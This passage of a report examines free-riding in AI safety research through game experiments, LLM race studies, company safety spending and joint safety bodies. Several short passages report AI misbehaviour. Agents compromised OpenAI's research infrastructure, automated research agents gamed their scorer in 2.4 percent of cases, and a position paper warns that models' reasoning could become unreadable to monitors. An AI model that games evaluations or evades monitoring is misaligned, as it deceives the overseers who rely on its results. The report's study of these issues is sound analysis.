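| Seventh | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth | 20 | 50 | 81 |

A longer expected future raised cooperation by about 14 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. The effect grew with experience because participants learned to defect when the game would probably end soon and to cooperate when it would probably continue.

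Participants still cooperated less than theory allows. With these payoffs, full cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least one third. Yet when that chance was 89.5 percent, 38 percent of participants defected in the first round of their first game, and 19 percent still did so in their fifteenth. The shortfall was much larger in some other experiments. Three had an 87.5 percent chance of another round and payoffs that made cooperation an equilibrium. In the first round of the seventh game, 86 percent of participants cooperated in one of these experiments, but only 30 to 35 percent did in the other two.

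Dal Bó and Fréchette trace much of this variation to doubt about the other player. The threshold for cooperation assumes a player is certain the other will follow a trigger strategy, but an unsure player also has to consider the loss from cooperating alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette's stricter test is whether cooperating is worthwhile when the other player is equally likely to follow a trigger strategy or to defect in every round. By the seventh game, 56 percent of participants cooperated in the opening round when the game passed this test, compared with 16 percent when it didn't. When cooperation was an equilibrium but failed the test, participants cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once.

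The same test can be applied to the three-firm game. Suppose a firm believes that both competitors will follow a trigger strategy with probability *p* and will otherwise never contribute. By contributing in the first round, the firm loses 5. If the competitors do follow the strategy, it gains 5 in every later round, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today. Contributing is worthwhile if

*p* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

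| Discount factor δ | Confidence a firm needs in both competitors |
|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 11% |

At a discount factor of 0.6, the three firms could in theory sustain full contributions, but each would need to be two-thirds sure that the others would contribute before it contributed itself. The experiments suggest that most firms would not start contributing. Three firms need a discount factor of about 0.67 to pass the even-odds test, in which contributing is worthwhile for a firm that sees a 50% chance of the others contributing. Even in games that pass this test, participants often fall short of full contributions.

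These results mostly come from pairs choosing between two actions, and the evidence from public goods games is weaker. *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) compared games with a fixed number of rounds and games with a random end. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the study did not find higher contributions when the end was random, but contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when participants knew the end. In an older experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal, participants did not know what contributing would cost the others. A 90 percent chance of another round raised contributions only slightly compared with a single round.

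An uncertain end therefore seems to prevent a late collapse more reliably than it raises contributions overall. The experiment by Anderson and colleagues mentioned earlier also suggests this. One possible reason is that a player who stops cooperating in a pair punishes only the person who defected, while in a larger group the same response also hurts everyone who contributed.

### Contributions that accumulate

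In the experiments described so far, participants start each round with an empty project. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, the laboratory test mentioned earlier, each group instead built up a stock that carried over from round to round. Groups did better when nobody could withdraw from the stock, though they still fell short of the efficient amount. They also accumulated more than the theory predicts for people who consider only the current stock, and their choices depended somewhat on members' past behavior. Some participants may therefore have rewarded or punished past contributions, which the model rules out. On this evidence, publication, which is also irreversible, should make companies more willing to add to others' work, but not enough to reach the efficient amount.

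### A race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival technology companies. In each round both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more money. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

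Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe at every level of risk. The table shows a player's expected earnings, in points, in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
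| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the race against a rival who always chooses Safe, and takes little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. But if both players always choose Unsafe at that maximum, they lose almost everything. When the maximum is 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so Unsafe play in that version is hardly a failure of cooperation.

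Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Instead, participants chose Unsafe in about 56 percent of rounds in both cases. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The researchers then added the version with a 10 percent maximum, and participants chose Unsafe in 64 percent of rounds, which suggests that they responded only to a large difference in risk.

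The other findings come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may simply have played more aggressively than others, and an analysis that allowed for this put the ratio at only about 1.3, which could be due to chance.

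The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate had the opposite sign. An experimenter could test for a causal effect by randomly assigning some players a handicap at the start.

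This game concerns safety effort and restraint, not research. Neither player discovers anything that the other can use, and a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. The game shows how people behave when caution could make them lose a race, but it does not test free-riding on safety findings or the effect of a shared hazard.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the race with language models instead of people. Each of seven models played against a copy of itself and produced 60 records of play. Over the first five rounds, the rate of choosing Unsafe was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The human average was 56 percent.

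GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices had little to do with what its opponent had just done, which was the best predictor of human choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. The earnings table shows that in both cases this was the better of the two uniform policies for the pair. Each copy of Opus faced an opponent that behaved just as it did, so these results don't show whether it would do the same against a different model.

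Instructions changed the results more than most other factors. Pham and colleagues told some models that they were playing a cautious executive and others a bold one. The boldest description raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent.

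Models may also play without understanding the game. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. It was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, so the result raises a doubt about the method but doesn't show that larger models were confused. Most of the seven were smaller, cheaper members of their families, so they are also a poor guide to the strongest systems.

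### Reasoning models and free-riding

An earlier experiment seemed to show that models cooperate less when they reason more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a contribution game with 20 tokens each. In every round, each copy could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another, or a group whose members could not. Some of the models tested answer directly, while OpenAI had trained the others to reason at length before answering.

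| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices at 5 tokens or less |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |

All four direct-answer models contributed more on average than any reasoning model. o1-mini's explanations of its choices often mentioned the gain from contributing nothing. But o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned for longer, which counts against the idea that reasoning itself causes free-riding. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from only one run each.

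In the original version of this game, run by Gürerk and colleagues, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end nearly all had joined the group with rewards and punishments. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. A model that prefers rewards could still help sustain cooperation, but it might deter free-riders less.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 one-off scenarios based on AI risks, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas. The share of cooperative choices in those dilemmas ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The older GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated in 79 and 84 percent of cases, more than GPT-5.1 at 44 percent and GPT-5.2 at 59 percent. Part of the 2025 pattern remains, but Claude 4.5 Opus, which cooperated most, can also reason at length. How a developer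 trains a model seems to matter more than whether it reasons, though one-off scenarios can't show whether a model would keep cooperating.

The benchmark also included stag hunts, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does. Cobben and colleagues compare these games to the adoption of safe practices. The models cooperated in only 57 percent of cases on average, ranging from 31 percent for GPT-5.2 to 85 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models can fail to adopt safe practices even when they have no incentive to free-ride, because they may not predict that the other side will cooperate.

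These results bear on safety research only if models influence companies' decisions. An executive might ask a model whether to publish a finding or how a competitor would respond. A company might also let an agent divide computing power among research projects or negotiate an exchange of findings with another company's agent. Both the model's tendencies and its instructions would then matter. An agent told to protect the company's lead might free-ride, while the same model told to build a lasting exchange might cooperate. Competitors would have trouble telling which instructions the agent had.

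If people make the decisions without such advice, the experiments with models provide almost no evidence about what companies will do. Even a model that matched the human average in the race would be a substitute only for people playing for £2, not for executives.

### From participants to companies

The most favourable results come from people who had played many repeated games, whereas AI companies are still in their first and can't start again with new partners after a failure. The 14-point effect of a longer future in the first laboratory game may therefore be a better guide to their behaviour than the 61-point effect in the fifteenth. But unlike the participants, companies have months to think, staff who can analyse the game and executives with experience of joint projects in other industries, so they may learn some of what participants learned without failing first.

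Higher stakes could raise or lower contributions. A student in an experiment may give up a few tokens out of kindness, but a board that owes duties to shareholders would find it harder to justify giving away findings worth millions. The shares of free-riders and conditional cooperators in the laboratory are therefore poor estimates for companies. But a company can also lose far more than a student if cooperation breaks down, and its reputation lasts beyond a single session. It may also employ researchers who care about safety, although they have to persuade the managers responsible for the budget.

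Lawyers change the conditions under which firms decide whether to contribute. They can draft contracts for the conditional pledges described earlier, which remove much of the doubt that kept participants from cooperating. They may also warn a company that discussing its plans with competitors could break competition law, which would leave each firm to guess what the others intend. Participants in the standard experiment had no such contracts or legal worries, and they saw exactly what had been contributed after every round.

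Firms of unequal size can disagree about who is free-riding, a problem that groups with equal endowments don't have. Suppose one firm spends 5 of a budget of 100 on published research and another spends 1 of a budget of 10. The larger firm gives five times as much, but half as large a share of its budget. If each judges fairness by the measure that favours it, both will think the other is free-riding. If both are conditional cooperators, they will then cut their contributions. Experimenters also deliberately set the payoffs in standard games so that no player gains enough to contribute alone, whereas a dominant firm might.

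The effect of doubt probably transfers to companies better than any particular percentage does, because it doesn't depend on kindness or confusion. A company that cares only about profit will hold back if it thinks its competitors are likely to, even when they would all gain from contributing. Doubt should be a larger obstacle for companies, since they know less about one another's research than participants know about one another's tokens.

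## What AI companies spend, publish and withhold

AI companies have to infer one another's contributions from voluntary disclosures, published papers and remarks by staff. The most detailed figures date from the second half of 2026, and they don't all measure safety research.

### Computing power and money

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI developers report how they divide their computing power. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capability work, so a broader definition of safety work would give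 a higher share. The sample week may also be unrepresentative.

Safety's share of a company's computing power can differ from its share of the company's research effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a leading model. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and each uses a quarter as much computing power as a colleague in capabilities. Safety then has 20 percent of the researchers but only 5.9 percent of the computing power. Anthropic's figure could therefore describe a large safety department, or a small one whose experiments use a lot of computing power.

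Anthropic has said less about money. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that the company's draft share prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, but acknowledged that safety competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, 6 percent of the research portion would be less than about $540 million over those six months, because the total includes the cost of serving customers. Salaries would be additional.

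OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's researchers use AI agents, but not what share of computing power goes to safety. In August, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing load (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring is a safety effort, but it protects OpenAI's own systems, and competitors learn nothing from it unless OpenAI publishes how it works. Comparing this 20 percent with Anthropic's 6 percent therefore doesn't show that OpenAI does more safety research.

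OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which it restrained its own development. After AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. A company can thus slow one model while hardly reducing its total training.

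Headlines about safety money can also mislead. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the non-profit that controls OpenAI pledged to give away $1 billion within a year. The money is for life science and health research, and for reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, none of which is alignment or interpretability research.

All these figures come from the companies or their affiliates, whose incentives depend on the audience. A company seeking governments' trust gains by appearing to spend heavily on safety, while one selling shares may want to reassure investors that safety won't cost them much. thezvi argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the public version of Anthropic's filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

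### What companies publish

Companies' papers are easier to count than their spending. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help identify those on safety and reliability. It covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities.

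| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 15% | 12% |

Companies therefore shared a substantial amount of safety knowledge, and other researchers used it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities. Of the three, only Google DeepMind also published more safety papers than any of these universities.

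The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing models, usually before release. The companies published much less about what happens once people use the products. After dividing credit for papers with authors at several institutions, Strauss and colleagues counted 9 company papers on medical uses and 8 on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities on each topic. Only 6 company papers dealt with behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered the risk that people become addicted to AI products or form relationships with them.

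This pattern fits the model in which firms pay for research with a private return. Alignment makes a chatbot more useful, whereas a study of harm to customers may help those customers sue. But Strauss and colleagues also attribute the pattern to a widespread belief within these companies that the greatest danger comes from the AI model itself. A company that held this belief would concentrate on alignment even without a commercial reason.

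The counts are incomplete, and they give a minor refinement the same weight as a breakthrough. The main database contained nothing from Anthropic, so the researchers took Anthropic's and OpenAI's work, including research blog posts, from the companies' websites, but they did not do the same for Meta. They also seem to have missed an OpenAI alignment paper with about 13,000 citations.

Companies and their researchers also release software. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, simulates adversarial situations to bring out misbehaviour in a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Petri to check their results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then released their own code and benchmarks. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) created a benchmark in *TASTE* to test whether AI can judge research proposals, but safety researchers must apply for access to it.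 Restricting access makes the benchmark closer to a club good, but can be justified because a public test may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test.

### Evidence of withholding

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI publication fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that suggests one reason. Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

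Those rules applied to generative AI papers in general, so they don't measure how much safety research the company held back. Google DeepMind was also changing from a pure research laboratory into the developer of a major product, and that change alone could have reduced how much it published.

Two accounts of how much safety work OpenAI publishes differ, but they could both be right because they cover different work. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there were developing safety systems but that most of the work went unpublished. That work was mainly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, and much of it may have been to make OpenAI's own products safer. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), which is a smaller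 body of work and easier to turn into papers.

Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and a former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Gao acknowledged that a typical colleague might feel more pressure than he did.

The essay includes more favourable accounts from Anthropic researchers. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another later said that researchers were very free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These are the impressions of a few people, some of them anonymous, and outsiders have no list of unpublished findings to check them against.

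### Crash data at self-driving car companies

Researchers have studied withholding more systematically in the self-driving car industry. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve company employees who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. Sharing these records could help every company prevent similar accidents, but companies rarely do it. Since software for sharing them already exists, the researchers concluded that the main obstacle is a lack of incentive.

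The interviews revealed two barriers to sharing. The records are expensive to prepare and contain clues about how a company's machine-learning system works, so sharing them is contentious even within a company. The interviewees also believed that safety knowledge gave their company a competitive edge.

Authorities in Europe and the United States require companies to report some data about crashes, but often only general facts such as the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. Companies seldom report more than they must. A legal duty to publish AI safety research might likewise produce papers that competitors couldn't use.

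Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their own cars handle them. An AI developer could likewise publish a test that exposes a flaw but keep its fix private. Competitors would then know what to look for, but each would have to pay to develop its own fix.

Twelve interviews can show that this attitude exists but not how common it is. The companies in the study were also hoarding rather than free-riding, because they had paid for their data and were denying others its benefit.

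### Innocent and commercial explanations

A company may leave a finding unpublished because writing it up takes too long, criminals could misuse it, or competitors would benefit from it. Findings withheld for lack of time should mostly be small engineering improvements, while those withheld for fear of misuse should be successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Findings withheld for commercial reasons should be the ones that would most help a rival or embarrass the company.

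The effort of writing a paper can't explain an embargo, because the paper is already written. The danger of publishing could explain some embargoes, but the former Google DeepMind researchers mentioned competitors and Gemini's reputation. The case for a commercial motive is therefore fairly good for generative AI papers at that company, but weaker for safety research and weaker still for other companies. At OpenAI, the difficulty of publishing a problem without a solution suggests concern about reputation, though a reviewer might also have feared causing unnecessary alarm.

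*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that most unpublished safety work goes unpublished for innocent reasons. This is plausible if each finding counts equally, since most findings are small, but it may not be true if findings are weighted by value. Suppose a company leaves 95 minor results unpublished for lack of time and withholds five major ones for commercial reasons. Innocent reasons then explain 95 percent of the unpublished results, but the five major ones may matter more to everyone else.

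OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls on the leading developers to share safety research. Each company would gain if the others followed that advice, so endorsing it is no evidence that a company will accept the burden of following it.

### Judging a competitor's contribution

To reciprocate, a company must know whether a competitor has contributed and how much the contribution is worth. It can confirm published contributions from papers and code, but assessing their worth requires judgement, and experts often disagree.

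Baig and colleagues measured this disagreement while building TASTE. AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed with colleagues from another pair an estimated 53 percent of the time. After discussion, the estimate was 68 percent for strongly held preferences. For a clearer test, the team kept only strongly held preferences in which the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. On the 92 comparisons that remained, estimated human agreement was 77 percent. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60 percent of the time.

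The 77 percent figure comes from drawing a score for each proposal at random from researchers in the other pair. Agreement was 83 percent when a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but that was the case for only 50 of the comparisons. The models' scores are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing.

The three-firm game shows how much errors of this size could matter. Suppose the firms receive one verdict each round on whether everyone contributed, and the verdict is right with probability *a*. If the verdict is no, the firms stop contributing for good.

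1. A firm that contributes gets 5 more than it would without cooperation, and cooperation continues with probability *a*.
2. A firm that cheats gets 10 more in that round, and cooperation continues with probability 1 − *a*.
3. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if δ ≥ 1/(3*a* − 1).

| Verdict is right | Discount factor needed |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 83% | 0.67 |
| 77% | 0.76 |
| 68% | 0.96 |
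| 60% | Cooperation impossible |

If the verdict is right at most two thirds of the time, no amount of patience is enough, because honest firms get punished too often and cheats too rarely. More judges would help. If three independent judges are each right 77 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right 87 percent of the time, and the patience threshold falls to 0.63.

The comparison is rough because agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and choosing the better of two proposals is different from deciding whether a company has done its share. Finished research should be easier to judge than a proposal, because the results are known. But TASTE left out the close cases, which companies would have to settle.

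Companies could compare their spending instead of judging the quality of each other's research, but it is hard to classify which spending counts as safety. Suppose 6 percent of a company's research computing goes to safety and another 10 percent serves safety and capabilities equally. The company can report 6 percent or 16 percent without changing its work. Competitors would need a common definition and someone to check that everyone used it.

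Outside assessors might do the checking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations that study or test AI systems (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic also plans to admit outside evaluators to verify its safety practices and track measures such as how it allocates computing power. This is mainly a check on safety effort. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes that assessors could also examine unpublished research to confirm that a company isn't hoarding important findings, but they would face the same difficulty in deciding which findings are important.

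### Automated safety research

AI may make some safety research much cheaper. Chen and colleagues had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents started with a survey of the published literature. Each then proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

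The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had also submitted ideas after working for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

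Each agent cost about $4 an hour in computing charges for the language model, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. The $128 excludes the cost of the processors that trained the models and the work of building reliable tests, which people still had to do.

The agents also benefited from shared knowledge. In a test on flattery, they closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score when they could read one another's results, and 17.1 percent when they couldn't. In a separate comparison, removing the literature survey lowered the figure from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each condition was run only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but automated researchers that start from published work would do somewhat worse if companies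 stopped publishing.

Lower costs would increase research without removing the incentive to free-ride. In the basic single-round model, if the cost of a unit of research halves, three firms acting separately fund 12 units instead of 6, while the amount that would be best for them as a group rises from 18 to 36. They spend the same total as before and still fund only a third of the group's best amount. The change matters more for a single large discovery. If a discovery costs 8 and is worth 6 to each firm, no firm would fund it alone, but if the cost falls to 4, any of them would gain by doing so.

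Cheaper research also affects the decision to publish, because a company loses less by revealing a method that competitors could rediscover for a few hundred dollars. Agents that document their own work also make it easier to write up. However, the agents in the study produced 1,601 methods. Competitors would have to find the few worth using, and the judgement needed to do that could become the scarce resource.

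These results apply to failures that researchers can already measure. TASTE suggests that AI is much less reliable at choosing research directions, and some of the hardest safety problems have no agreed test. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a separate study of a harder problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model supervises a more capable one.

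OpenAI notes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. But the same system could work on capabilities, where results are often easier to measure. If automation lowers the cost of capability research faster than the cost of safety research, companies may do more safety research and still fall further behind what their systems require.

### Why the record can't identify free-riding

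Free-riding is the difference between what a company spends on safety research and what it would spend if it couldn't rely on others, and nobody observes the second amount. In the basic model, three identical firms might each fund 2 units of safety research, although any of them would fund 6 if the others did nothing. A firm that values safety knowledge only a third as much would also fund 2 units if it were the only developer. All four firms would report the same spending, but only the first three would be free-riding.

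Changes in spending and publication over time are also hard to interpret. A company could double its safety budget because the danger has grown, because customers want more reliable products or because competitors have started to contribute. The company could still be free-riding by relying on others for too much of the additional research now needed. If it publishes less, it may be withholding more of its research, doing less of it or releasing software instead of papers.

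Outsiders could learn more from a sudden change at one company, as long as it didn't also alter the other companies' reasons for doing research. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Competitors should have done more research to make up for the loss if they had been free-riding on that team, and less if they had been reciprocating. But the disbanding might also have changed their view of the danger or allowed them to hire the team's researchers, and either could have raised their spending. A better test would be a company that had to stop publishing for a reason unrelated to AI safety, such as a legal dispute over its finances.

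## Cases of joint safety research, in AI and in older industries

Companies that fund research or share findings through a joint body usually have to decide who belongs, who pays and who sees the results. These terms are better evidence about free-riding than each company's own spending. AI companies have set up several joint arrangements since 2023. Some produce safety research, while others share warnings about attacks or set standards for safety effort.

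### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum still had only six members when its director, Meserole (2026), testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026.

Members pay for the Forum through fees. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, or an average of $500,000 per member. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and clearly intends to contribute. The last condition comes closest to a rule against free-riding, but the report mentions no minimum contribution and no penalty for a member that shares nothing.

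In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get past safeguards ("jailbreaks"); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons. Sharing is voluntary. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. The update did not give the number of items shared or name the firms that shared them, so outsiders can't tell whether all six contribute.

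The shared information is a club good, and a member could easily free-ride on it. Suppose each of the six finds ten jailbreaks a year. A member has 60 to work with whether or not it shares its own ten, because it receives the other 50 either way. If the others expelled it, it would have only ten. Expulsion would therefore be a strong threat, provided the members could tell a firm that was hiding jailbreaks from one that had found none.

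The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This would protect more people, since an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. It would also make membership less valuable, unless the non-members had to share in return.

### Funds for outside researchers

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, set it up in late 2023, and it totals $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum took over the fund after its original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent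 bottlenecks.

One grant supported a 322-question test of whether AI models can help people troubleshoot experiments with viruses. Some of the questions include original micrographs. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so a company that never paid into the fund can benefit as much as one that did. Another grantee wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help someone make a bacterial weapon. The material was still unpublished, pending a review of whether it was too dangerous to release.

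The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the project had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, charities and public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia also supported it. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries and would average about £450,000 each if they used the whole fund. Researchers also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. The institute planned a second round for the summer.

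These contributions are easy to check because most of them are money, but companies that give nothing face no obvious consequence. The department's list of supporters did not include Google or Meta, which can use the published research on the same terms as OpenAI. Companies must therefore have reasons to give other than access to the findings, such as the government's goodwill. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, gave the further reason that independent teams can test assumptions and approaches that differ from the company's own.

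The sums are tiny compared with what the companies earn or spend. Microsoft, with revenue of about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, took in the equivalent of the whole AI Safety Fund every 22 minutes. OpenAI's £5.6 million (about $7.6 million) was about 0.06 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. The entire Alignment Project, at about $36 million, equals 0.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

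Companies do most of their safety research in their own laboratories and publish some of the results, so the small size of the joint funds doesn't mean that companies spend little on safety research. At this size, joint funds can only supplement that work, but they may still matter for exploratory research that no company would fund by itself.

### Research by competing laboratories

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several smaller organisations jointly wrote a position paper on monitoring AI models' written reasoning, a safety method they feared losing. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so people or other AI systems can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that new training methods might make this reasoning unreadable or misleading.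 It urged developers to study what keeps the reasoning readable, measure how well they can monitor it, and consider this when deciding how to train and release models.

Anyone can read the paper, and its author list shows which companies took part. Writing it took only some of the researchers' time, but following its advice could be expensive. Suppose a new training method would make a model cheaper to run but its reasoning unreadable. A company that rejected the method would be paying for safety effort, and perhaps exercising restraint, while its competitors could adopt the method and undercut it. A company's name on the paper is therefore weak evidence that it would follow the advice when doing so is expensive.

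OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer by running safety evaluations on each other's publicly available models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), they did so partly to find problems that each developer's own tests had missed. Both published their results on August 27. Each could see whether the other had done its share, and either could refuse to take part again. An exchange between two firms thus avoids much of the uncertainty about contributions that arises in a larger group.

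The exercise covered only released models. Lawfare suggests that the companies may have feared that regulators would object to joint work on unreleased ones. Commercial secrecy is another plausible reason. Testing before release would be more useful, because the developer could fix a problem before customers encountered it, but it would also show a competitor what the developer was about to release.

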